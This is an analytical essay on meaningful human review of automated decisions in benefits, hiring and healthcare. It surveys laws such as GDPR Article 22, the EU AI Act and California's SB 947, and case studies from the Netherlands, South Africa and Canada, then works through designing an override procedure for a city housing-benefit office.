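The light reporting requirement is harder to copy outside aviation. The FAA can ask for explanations only when it wants them because aviation has other checks. Flight recorders preserve evidence, investigators look into serious accidents, and the pilot is on board and shares the consequences. A benefits officer who makes a bad exception will still be paid and may never learn what happened to the claimant. A benefits office therefore needs to record every override, including successful ones. The incomplete log entry before Lion Air Flight 610 shows how a successful override can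 leave the next person exposed to the same fault.

Pilots also practise emergencies in simulators and have to pass regular checks. Staff who are given similar authority without similar practice may use that authority for the first time in a real case.

The problem at Überlingen can also arise in a hospital when two people act on the same resource. If doctors on different wards each override the ranking, they may send two patients to one bed. The hospital can let either doctor object to the ranking but require both to make changes through one bed manager, who can see all of them.

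The problems with the 737 MAX also have close parallels in ordinary software. A nurse may correct a patient's priority score, but the system then recalculates it overnight and restores the old figure. A benefits officer may be able to stop an automated payment but not to calculate and issue the right one, which leaves the claimant with nothing. An override must stay in effect, and staff must still be able to do the job after using it.

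An emergency clause will not help with most bad office decisions, because they are not emergencies. The captain of Flight 3411 had emergency authority but could not use it, because nothing threatened the aircraft's safety. In Arkansas, many people were getting too few hours of care every week, but a nurse with a pilot's emergency powers could have acted only when one of them was in immediate danger.

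## What the law requires of human review

The legal requirements for human review in benefit claims or recruitment are spread across administrative, data protection, AI and employment law, whereas a pilot's emergency authority is set out in a few lines of regulation. These areas of law also use different words for similar things, so it helps to ask of each law when a person must be involved, what counts as involvement, and what that person must be able to do. Many laws answer only one or two of these questions, so an organisation can comply with them and still have a review that corrects no errors.

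### When a person must be involved

Under a long-standing rule of English common law, a public body may not "fetter" a discretion that a statute gives it, meaning it may not fix its answer in advance and refuse to consider anything else. The leading judgment is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The Board of Trade gave grants towards new equipment, usually 20 per cent of the price, but its policy was to refuse them for items under £25.

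The company argued that the Board could not bind itself like this, but lost on this point. Lord Reid accepted that a ministry with a multitude of similar applications would develop a policy precise enough to be called a rule. He saw nothing wrong with that if the ministry was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The ministry did not have to hold an oral hearing or change its mind.

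A public hospital could therefore adopt a policy of giving its beds to the patients with the highest scores. But if its software discarded the nurse's note about the breathing tube and nobody read it, Mrs Ortega's family could argue that the hospital had refused to listen. That argument works only if the hospital had discretion in the first place. A legislature can remove that discretion, as Australia did when it wrote its aged-care formula into binding rules.

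In Germany, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion and no room for judgement in applying the law. Section 24 requires an authority using automation to consider relevant facts from the person concerned that the automated procedure would have missed. On a tax return, a taxpayer can provide such facts in a free-text field, and an official must then look at that part of the return.

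The German test bars software from making decisions that call for judgement, but whether a decision calls for judgement depends on how the legislature wrote the law. A government that wants to automate a benefit can replace "reasonable costs" with a fixed sum, which removes the discretion that required an official.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It covers both companies and public bodies, and it applies to hand-written rules as well as AI. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

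Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation can try to avoid it by putting an employee at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union made that harder on 7 December 2023 in Case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the facts behind the score, and said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

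The ruling closed a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because it had not calculated it. The same reasoning could apply to a company that ranks job applicants for employers who read only the top 50. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case, the plaintiffs have had to argue instead that the software company acted as the employers' agent. The Court of Justice did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply, and a lender that often approves people with poor scores could reasonably argue that it makes its own decisions.

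Britain has moved in the other direction. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software make most significant decisions alone, but it must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data, and would still apply to the hospital's ranking. For most other decisions, the law now guarantees human review only afterwards, on request. That may be enough for a credit application, which a lender can reconsider later, but it protects people poorly when the harm is immediate.

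The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems even when a person makes the final decision. The high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits (Annex III), and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

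| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a use in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a product under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older system outside the public sector | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |

A system counts as "older" if it was on the market or in use before the relevant duties began. An employer that installs a screening tool in 2026 and never significantly changes it may never have to comply, and the vendor can keep selling the same model. Scores become less accurate as populations change, so older systems most need redesigning, but the exemption gives vendors a reason to delay.

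Employment law adds narrower duties. California's SB 947, signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 to decisions to discipline or dismiss employees, but not to hiring (final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). An employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employee must get a written notice and can ask for a description of the data used. Neither duty applies if the system is only one influence among several.

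The law also does not define "solely" or "primarily". Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because his scanner was idle for too long, and a manager reads the recommendation together with two years of appraisals. The employer could say the software was a minor factor. But once a public enforcer has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers therefore have good reason to record what else the manager considered.

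The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, goes further for the most serious decisions. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so their protection depends on whether their government has passed the necessary law.

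### What counts as involvement

In guidelines they adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". They also said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A manager who confirms every dismissal without opening the file would not meet this standard.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's decisions to close the accounts of drivers whom it suspected of fraud after its software flagged them. A lower court had accepted that people made these decisions, because a specialist team investigated and two employees had to agree. The appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to do. An organisation that relies on human review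 should expect to have to prove what its reviewers did, because describing the procedure may not be enough.

The new British law treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The law does not fully define the phrase, but organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can add detail through regulations. The definition matters because an organisation whose reviewers are meaningfully involved does not have to offer the safeguards in Article 22C.

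California's test is more concrete but easier to satisfy. The reviewer must corroborate the decision using either "data that was collected or used to produce" the system's output or other relevant information, such as appraisals, examples of the employee's work and interviews with witnesses. Because either is enough, the reviewer in the warehouse could open the same scanner log, see the same idle minutes and confirm the dismissal. The log would not show whether the scanner was broken or the worker had stopped to help an injured colleague.

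The California Legislature's *SB 947* analysis describes an earlier, stronger version of the bill that required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' right to sue. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can now enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which may cost a large employer less than the investigation would have.

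The weaker check still has some value. A reviewer who looks at the original data can discover that the software mixed up two employees or added up the minutes wrongly, much as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores. But the reviewer can find only mistakes in how the software handled its data, not facts missing from the data.

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a critical blog post about the law, connects this problem to Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company wrote that its system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. When this drew criticism, Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. The post also cites the researcher Ben Wagner, who calls processes that include people only as rubber stamps "quasi-automation". SB 947 would require someone to check each dismissal that rested primarily on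 the system, so it would no longer be enough for Amazon that supervisors could step in. The check might, however, use only the system's own records.

### What the reviewer must be able to do

The laws also differ in how much power they give the person they involve.

| Law | When that person acts | Power the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against fettering | When someone has something new to say | To consider it and depart from the policy |
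| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, after an automated decision based on contract or consent | To intervene, though the article does not say how |
| AI Act, Article 14 | While a high-risk system is in use | To disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| SB 947 | Before a dismissal or disciplinary decision | To prevent the employer from using the output |
| Platform Work Directive | During regular oversight and before an account is closed | To override automated decisions |

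SB 947 gives the reviewer only a veto. The employer may not use an output that the reviewer concludes is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A veto is enough to save someone's job, but it would not be enough in home care, where an assessor who rejects a funding level must be able to set a different one.

Article 14 of the AI Act has the most detailed requirements. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output and decide not to use the system in a particular case. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This division of duties is sensible because an employer can't add an override to software it bought, but it does decide whether its staff may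 use one.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its bad recommendations. The Act does not require anyone to show that reviewers catch errors.

Article 14 of the AI Act is also hard to reconcile with a binding score. If staff must be able to disregard the output in any particular situation, a hospital could not require its doctors always to follow a high-risk model's ranking. But the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the same hospital could make a points table binding under the Act, even if the table was less accurate than the model. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the table, because it covers any automated processing of personal data.

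The Platform Work Directive addresses some of the reasons staff do not use their formal authority. It requires platforms to provide enough people for effective oversight. It also addresses the possibility that reviewers fear their employer, which few other laws do, by prohibiting platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising them for doing their job, including overriding automated decisions.

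### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

All these requirements assume that the danger comes from the machine. In the Netherlands, people applied a rigid rule themselves and judges approved it.

Dutch parents could claim a benefit towards the cost of childcare but had to pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share, the tax authority, which ran the scheme, withdrew her whole benefit for the year. In a hypothetical case where childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €9,000, a parent who could document only €2,400 of her €3,000 share would have to repay the entire €9,000.

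Parents appealed, but for years the country's highest general administrative court, a division of the Council of State, agreed that the law obliged the tax authority to reclaim the full amount. It made no difference if the childcare agency had kept poor records or if repayment would ruin the parent. Officials reviewed objections and judges heard appeals, but none of them believed they could consider hardship.

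The tax authority made matters worse by using a risk model to choose which claims staff should check. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. But the model mainly affected who was checked, while the size of the debt followed from the legal reading, which would have been as harsh if officials had picked files at random.

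On 23 October 2019, the Dutch Council of State abandoned its all-or-nothing reading of the childcare benefit law in two judgments (ECLI:NL:RVS:2019:3535 and 3536). It ruled that parents could keep the benefit for costs they had shown they paid, and that the tax authority could reclaim less than the full amount if full repayment would be disproportionate. The court reinterpreted the existing law, so the authority could have had this discretion all along.

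By then the debts had driven many families into poverty. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, parliament, officials and the administrative courts. The government resigned the following month. In 2021 the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

Parliament added a hardship clause to the law in 2020. Having one earlier would probably have helped, but judges who thought parliament wanted strictness could have read it narrowly too. An auditor who checked only whether a person had been involved in each decision would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have needed to ask officials what they could do for a parent with a small gap in her paperwork, and to report a problem if they said they could do nothing.

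### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. About 8 million people now receive R370 a month. From April 2022, applicants could apply only online. The agency that runs the grant checked each application against government databases and asked banks how much money had gone into the applicant's account that month. Anyone who received more than the limit, now R624, was ineligible.

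In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa described what these checks missed. The databases listed people as employed or studying when they no longer were. The bank check counted every deposit as income, including money that someone was holding for a relative. So a woman could lose her grant if her sister, who had no bank account, used the woman's account to receive R700.

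She could not correct this on appeal, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new information. Whoever decided the appeal had to use the same records that had led to the refusal. Reviewing the same records will usually give the same answer, so a failed appeal was weak evidence that the refusal was right.

The National Treasury told the court that a grant on this scale needed protection against fraud, and that no other method was as reliable as the bank check. The judge accepted that the risk of abuse was huge. But he found that the state was using the checks to keep eligible people out and save money, and he called the fully automated bank check unfair and unreasonable.

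The number of people approved fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when the new regulations came in. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes the drop to the digital process. But part of the drop came from the income limit, which the same regulations cut from R595 to R350 and a settlement later raised to R624.

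In January 2025 the judge struck down both checks and ordered the agency to accept applications at its offices. He also deleted the word "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" rely on new evidence in an appeal. He did not require an official to decide every claim, and he objected to giving officials unfettered discretion when the two checks disagreed. His order would let applicants tell the authority something new, which Lord Reid thought they should always be able to do.

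The government appealed. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that, at the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or internet access. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not given judgment on 25 November, and that the government's plan for a permanent basic income was on hold until it ruled.

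Much of that cost comes from parts of the order unrelated to automation, such as raising the grant and the income limit. The Supreme Court of Appeal could reverse those parts and still uphold the findings on how the agency checks claims. The ban on new evidence looks hardest to defend, because the government's lawyers conceded in the High Court that the appeal process was too narrow.

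## Designing an override that staff can use

In South Africa, an official hearing a grant appeal might sympathize with the applicant, but the regulations barred her from considering the new facts she needed. An override can fail at several points like this one, and tracing a hypothetical case through the process helps to find them.

Suppose a city pays a housing benefit of €150 a week. It sends each claimant a review form once a year, and its software stops payments to anyone who doesn't return it within 28 days. Mr Lowe hasn't returned his. He can barely read, and the neighbour who used to fill in his forms moved away in the spring. His rent and income haven't changed, so he still qualifies.

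### Who holds the power

The city could give the power to the frontline employee who deals with Mr Lowe. She is the most likely to hear about the neighbour, but persistent claimants can also put pressure on her, as the shop owners did with the car-parts managers. A reviewer in another office is harder to pressure but knows only what is in the file. A manager has the most authority but the least time. One workable split is to let frontline staff put a stop on hold and have a reviewer decide the case. A mistaken hold does little harm because it is easy to reverse.

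Some decisions are serious enough to require two people. In its TechDispatch briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls this the four-eyes principle and describes two forms of it. In the sequential form, a second person checks the first one's decision. In the parallel form, both judge the case without knowing the other's view. The parallel form takes more resources and can't help if both people are looking at the same misleading screen, but it stops one from simply agreeing with the other. The two may also disagree, so the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a written tie-breaker procedure.

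The checklist also has organisations state the power to override in the task description of whoever holds it. Local managers at some Polish job centres banned overrides that the rules allowed. An employee whose task description includes the power can at least point to it if a manager imposes such a ban.

### Three ways to write the grounds

An exception clause can be a closed list. The city's list might let payments continue if the claimant was in hospital, lost a close relative or moved house during the 28 days. Staff can apply such a list quickly and consistently, and claimants can see what counts. But nobody thought to include a neighbour moving away, so Mr Lowe would still lose his payments. Because a closed list is itself a set of rules, it can also cover people who don't need it. A woman who spent one night in hospital would qualify even if she had the rest of the 28 days to fill in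 the form.

The city could instead use a general test that lets payments continue where stopping them would be "clearly unreasonable in this case". Mr Lowe would probably keep his money, though a strict reviewer might say he should have asked someone else for help. A lenient reviewer might think it clearly unreasonable to stop anyone's rent money over a form, and so make an exception for everyone, which would effectively abolish the rule. The word "clearly" helps a little, because reviewers would have to follow the rule unless they saw an obvious reason not to, much as with Schauer's presumptive rules.

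The third form is a list that ends with a catch-all ground, such as "or another circumstance that made it similarly hard to reply in time". To apply it, a reviewer has to work out what the listed grounds have in common. Each one could keep a person from dealing with their post through no fault of their own. Losing the only person who read their post to them could do the same, so it could qualify too.

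| Form of clause | Mr Lowe | One night in hospital | Simply forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed list | Loses payments | Keeps payments | Loses payments |
| General test | Probably keeps them | Probably loses them | Depends on the reviewer |
| List with residual ground | Keeps them if the reviewer sees the likeness | Keeps payments | Loses payments |

A closed list suits an office with inexperienced staff or a history of favouritism, while a general test suits one with few cases and experienced reviewers. For a large benefits office, a list with a residual ground is usually the best choice, because the listed grounds guide reviewers without limiting them to what the drafters foresaw. The main danger is that cautious staff will treat the listed grounds as the only safe ones. Guidance can counter this with examples of cases that succeeded and failed under the residual ground, and the city can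 add recurring reasons to the list.

None of the three forms requires reviewers to consider hardship. If the city thinks losing €150 a week is too harsh a penalty for forgetting a form, it should change the penalty rather than hope reviewers will stretch the exception.

### Evidence and time

A hospital can confirm that someone was a patient, but there is usually no document to show that a neighbour moved away. If the city insists on documents, it will get fewer false explanations, but it will also favour people who are good at paperwork, who are the least likely to have missed the form. It could instead accept Mr Lowe's account by telephone and check it against his file, where his earlier forms are in someone else's handwriting. The standard of proof can rise with the money at stake. A phone call might be enough to continue a weekly payment, while a claim for two years of arrears would need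 documents.

How long these checks take depends on the question. The EDPS notes that a reviewer can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows an offence. The city should therefore time its reviewers on real cases before it sets a quota. The checklist's working conditions include a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during reviews, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. The European Union briefing cites social media moderators as a warning, since many have seconds to judge violent or abusive material and get no psychological support.

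### What an override costs the person who makes it

If reviewers have to write a paragraph to disagree with the software but nothing to agree with it, they have a small reason to agree in every case. *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's commentary on the checklist, warns that in a busy office this imbalance can quietly turn a recommendation into the decision.

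Fear of blame is a larger deterrent. The city can reduce it by judging reviewers on the reasons they had at the time rather than on how the case turned out. If Mr Lowe is later found to have invented the neighbour, the reviewer who checked the handwriting still did her job. The EDPS also wants organisations to look for the underlying causes of a failure instead of a scapegoat. Some deterrent should remain, though, because staff could easily use overrides to favour friends if they didn't have to record their name and a reason.

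Removing the threat of punishment may not be enough. The European Union briefing describes a study of hiring and lending by the European Commission's research centre, involving 1,400 professionals. Some got recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness, even when those interests were only implicit. Reviewers at the city will probably notice if their managers care mainly about the benefits bill, regardless of the guidance.

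### While the case waits

If the city stops Mr Lowe's payments and restores them two weeks later, he gets his €300 back but may already be behind with his rent. If it keeps paying for those two weeks and then decides to stop, it may not recover the €300. For a single claimant, continuing to pay is better.

Suppose that, across the whole office, the software flags 400 cases a week and reviewers eventually stop payments in half of them. Each week of delay then costs the city 200 × €150, or €30,000, for each weekly batch of cases. Because the city pays for the delay, it has a good reason to decide quickly. If payments stopped during the review, claimants would bear the cost and the city would save money by being slow.

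### What reviewers see on the screen

If the reviewer first sees "Stop payment" on her screen, she starts from the software's answer. The software could instead show her the file and have her record her own decision before it displays its result. Many experiments use this sequence, and *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains that comparing people's first and final answers shows how much they relied on the advice. Prison staff in Catalonia recorded no first answer, so their high rate of agreement is hard to interpret. The EDPS thinks the sequence can reduce automation bias where there is time for it, as when radiologists read a scan before seeing the AI's opinion.

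People who record their own judgement before seeing a recommendation still move a long way towards it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation and then made a final forecast. They gave the recommendation a weight of about 0.65 when it came from a company's AI system and 0.55 when it came from a human expert. At a weight of 0.65, someone who first forecast 100 and then saw a recommendation of 200 would finish at 165. That may be sensible if the advice is good. We can't tell from these figures whether making a forecast first helped, because that would take a comparison with people who skipped it. Reviewers in a hurry may also type in any first answer just to reach the next screen.

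**Reasons and missing data.** Showing the software's reasons is a popular idea with mixed results. The EDPS cites one study in which explanations reduced automation bias and another in which they increased over-reliance, and the clinicians who chose antidepressants did worse when given a simple explanation of a wrong recommendation. A list of the data the software lacks may be more useful, because it shows the reviewer where she can learn something new. For Mr Lowe it might read "no telephone contact attempted; last four forms completed by a helper". This suggestion is based on how people come to know more than a system does, and it still needs to be tested in an experiment. The checklist also calls for confidence scores, but one would be no use here, because the form is certainly late and the software has no data on why.

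**Equal effort.** In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. Extra work on rejections therefore discourages both good and bad overrides. It could help an office whose staff override too often, but it is the wrong design for one whose staff rarely override.

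In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving a short research proposal. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that relied on invented references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write a reason either way, which made both choices harder.

| | No reason required | Reason required |
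|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

This is the most encouraging of these results, because the students became more selective rather than just more negative. But the 129 students in this comparison did the task once, and many of their reasons were shallow. A reviewer on her tenth case of the day may paste in the reason she gave for the ninth. Neither experiment compared requiring a reason for both choices with requiring one only for rejections, so the case for making both choices take equal effort is good but indirect.

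The form should have a free-text field for facts that no other field covers, and a person has to read it before payments stop. Otherwise it will have no effect, like the notes that Australian assessors write but the algorithm doesn't use. Mr Lowe can't fill in a text box, so staff need to be able to type what he tells them on the phone. Software can help by picking out cases. The European Union briefing suggests that a benefits system should alert a person when income records conflict or a claimant reports hardship that no document shows. None of the experiments here tested a free-text field. The main risk is that if thousands of claimants fill it in, the city will be tempted to have software read all the entries.

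An override may also make staff more willing to follow the system. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who earned more for accurate predictions of hourly bicycle rentals. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 51.1 per cent chose the model, compared with 73.9 per cent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bicycles. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference.

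A home-care agency could try something similar by letting assessors move a funding level up or down by one and escalate larger changes. But willingness to use a model doesn't guarantee accuracy, and most office staff have to use the system anyway. A small adjustment also wouldn't help Mr Lowe, because his payments either continue or stop.

### Software that may grant but not refuse

The city could use asymmetric automation, in which software can continue payments but only a person can stop them. Errors that nobody reviews then favour the claimant, and reviewers spend their time where a mistake would do the most harm. This works only if granting something to one person doesn't deny it to another. It wouldn't work for hospital beds, because software that gives Mr Hale the last bed also refuses it to Mrs Ortega.

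Canada uses this design for visitor visas. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began with applications from China and India in 2018 and extended the system to all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the general method. Software applies rules that officers wrote or that machine learning derived from past files. The software approves the eligibility of routine applications, and an officer then does the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the software's approval. Officers fully review all other applications.

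According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the department can assess the eligibility of simple files 87 per cent faster. Officers also fully review a share of the files that the software would approve, as a check on the system.

Sorting can still influence a refusal even if the software never recommends one. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 800 of them deserve a visa. The software clears 500 of the 800, and officers get the other 500 files. Officers should now refuse two in five of the applications they see, up from one in five before the software was introduced. An officer who works through such files all day may come to expect a reason to refuse, even though nobody has marked any file as suspicious.

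IRCC has taken precautions against this. It trains officers that the software not approving an application doesn't mean they should refuse it, according to *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (IRCC, 2026). A separate tool looks for patterns of fraud and helps select files for verification, but the department doesn't pass the tool's output directly to the officers who decide. The department's impact assessment of the visitor-visa system, studied in *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), states that officers don't see the sorting rules or the software's analysis either.

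Officers do see other material that software prepares. Some IRCC tools write notes summarising each file, and an officer may never look for what a summary leaves out. Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, an immigration lawyer's account based partly on documents obtained from the government, also describes a spreadsheet tool called Chinook. It shows officers many applications on one screen and can generate standard refusal notes. IRCC stresses that Chinook contains no AI and makes no recommendations, and the tool displays a warning to officers that it doesn't replace reading the documents.

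Officers rely more on summaries when they have less time. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. She argues that officers are more likely to look for reasons to refuse an application once it has been flagged as high-risk. Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, notes that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the software sorted them. IRCC replies that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration.

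These lawyers mostly see clients whose applications went badly, and no independent review has tested whether the sorting leads to uneven results. The Canadian case therefore shows how sorting could affect refusals, but not that it has. Sorting also affects who waits. Das and colleagues reported that applicants described delays that disrupted job offers and a family's plans for a birth, while the department rated the system's overall impact as moderate.

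An office that copies this design could mix unmarked routine files into every reviewer's queue. Reviewers would keep seeing straightforward approvals, and the office would find out how often they refused people the software would have approved.

### Training and the power to suspend the system

Much of the training for reviewers should consist of cases the system got wrong. The EDPS cites research in which exposing people to failures during training reduced automation bias. Reviewers need to know the rules behind the decision as well as the software. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Under the checklist, organisations re-evaluate their oversight procedures when the system changes, because earlier training may no longer apply. They also run regular tests in which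 staff decide cases without the software, which should slow the loss of skill.

An override fixes one case at a time. If the scanner fails and the software records every form from one district as missing, Mr Lowe's reviewer could spend the week correcting the same fault. The EDPS therefore recommends "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factories where any worker can halt production. A reviewer who suspects a fault across many cases could then pause the whole system without fear of reprisal. DLA Piper adds that the organisation should decide in advance who can pause the system and how quickly.

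An organisation that lets staff pause an automated procedure has to decide what happens during the pause. For a city's payment system, the safe choice is to keep making the same payments as last week. A hospital that suspended its ranking of patients would need a doctor who had practised allocating beds without it.

The EDPS wrote its checklist as a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Its precautions are sensible, but no one has tested them together. Like Green, the EDPS thinks an organisation should fix a system that needs frequent overrides before using it.

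### A specification for a benefits office

The city could put its choices on one page. The numbers are starting points for a trial.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Software's role | It may continue payments. It may propose a stop when a form has not arrived within 28 days, but may not carry one out. |
| Who decides | A trained reviewer decides. Frontline staff can put any proposed stop on hold. |
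| Second review | Before any stop, a second reviewer judges the case without seeing the first one's view. A senior reviewer settles disagreements. |
| Grounds | Hospital stay, death of a close relative, house move, or another circumstance that made it similarly hard to reply in time. |
| Evidence | The claimant's account, by any means, checked against the file. Documents only for large arrears. |
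| Time | 30 minutes per review on average, at most ten reviews a day, and no other duties during reviews. |
| Screen | The file, the claimant's own words and a list of missing data come first. The reviewer records a view, then sees the software's reason for proposing a stop. |
| Effort | One written reason, whether the reviewer confirms or overrides. |
| Protection | No targets for stops or overrides, and no discipline for an honest decision with a recorded reason. |
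| Meanwhile | Payments continue. Reviewers aim to decide within ten working days, and payments still continue if they are late. |
| After an override | The software can't propose a stop for the same form again. |
| Suspension | Any reviewer can pause all proposed stops. The head of service investigates within one working day. |
| Training | Past failures, the benefit rules and monthly practice without the software. |

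The page is of little use without enough staff to carry it out. At 30 minutes each, 400 flagged cases a week need 200 reviewer hours. A full-time reviewer might have 25 hours a week for cases after training, meetings and breaks, so the city needs eight reviewers at work. If reviewers would stop payments in half the cases, the second reviews add 200 × 30 minutes, or 100 hours a week, which takes four more reviewers. If each reviewer is away one week in six for holidays or illness, keeping 12 at work means employing 12 ÷ (5/6) = 14.4, rounded up to 15 people.

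If the city pays for only six reviewers at work, they will have 150 hours for 600 reviews, or 15 minutes per review. That might be enough time to confirm that a form is missing, but probably not to reach Mr Lowe by phone and find out why. The city would do better to flag fewer cases. If a telephone reminder in the third week brought in a quarter of the late forms, 300 cases would remain. Those would take 225 hours to review, and nine reviewers at work would be enough. The call might also reach Mr Lowe before the software proposed anything.

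## Deciding how many exceptions to allow

Overriding a procedure for one person often leaves fewer overrides for others. The city can let Mr Lowe keep his housing benefit without taking it from another claimant, but if the duty doctor gives Mrs Ortega the only free bed in the high-dependency unit, the next patient who deserves an exception will have to do without. When overrides are scarce, an organisation has to decide how many to allow, and its staff have to decide which cases are worth one.

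### What runs out

Scarce benefits, such as hospital beds or subsidised flats, can limit the number of exceptions, as can a tight budget or an impatient manager. A caseworker who has already asked for three exceptions this week may get a sceptical hearing for the fourth, however strong the case. Targets can also limit exceptions. The reported target for nH Predict, for example, could have left little room for extra days of care.

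Reviewers' time can also run out. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking the output of AI systems, gives the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases that need review, L is the time a proper review takes and C is the time reviewers have. If V × L is larger than C, staff have to skip cases or rush them. The paper cites research on patent examiners who got less time per application after a promotion. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Granting is probably easier for an examiner in a hurry, because refusing means finding a reason. In a benefits office, it may be easier to confirm whatever the software proposed.

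### Using an override now or keeping it

Pokharel and colleagues model a caseworker who can override a default rule at most K times in T periods. In each period, two households need the same place, and the rule gives it to the worse-off one. If the other household would benefit more, the gain from overriding, Δ, is the difference in benefit, which the caseworker can see. Otherwise, Δ is zero and the caseworker has no reason to override.

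She should use an override only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. With t periods left, including this one, and k overrides in hand, she overrides if

Δ ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

V is the total benefit she can expect from the remaining periods if she uses her overrides as well as possible. The right-hand side is therefore how much more benefit she can expect if she starts the next period with k overrides rather than one fewer.

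Suppose the hospital lets its duty doctor change the bed order once in three nights. On half of all nights the order is already right, so she can gain nothing by changing it. On the other nights, the gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so larger gains are rarer. One unit of gain could be one day less in hospital.

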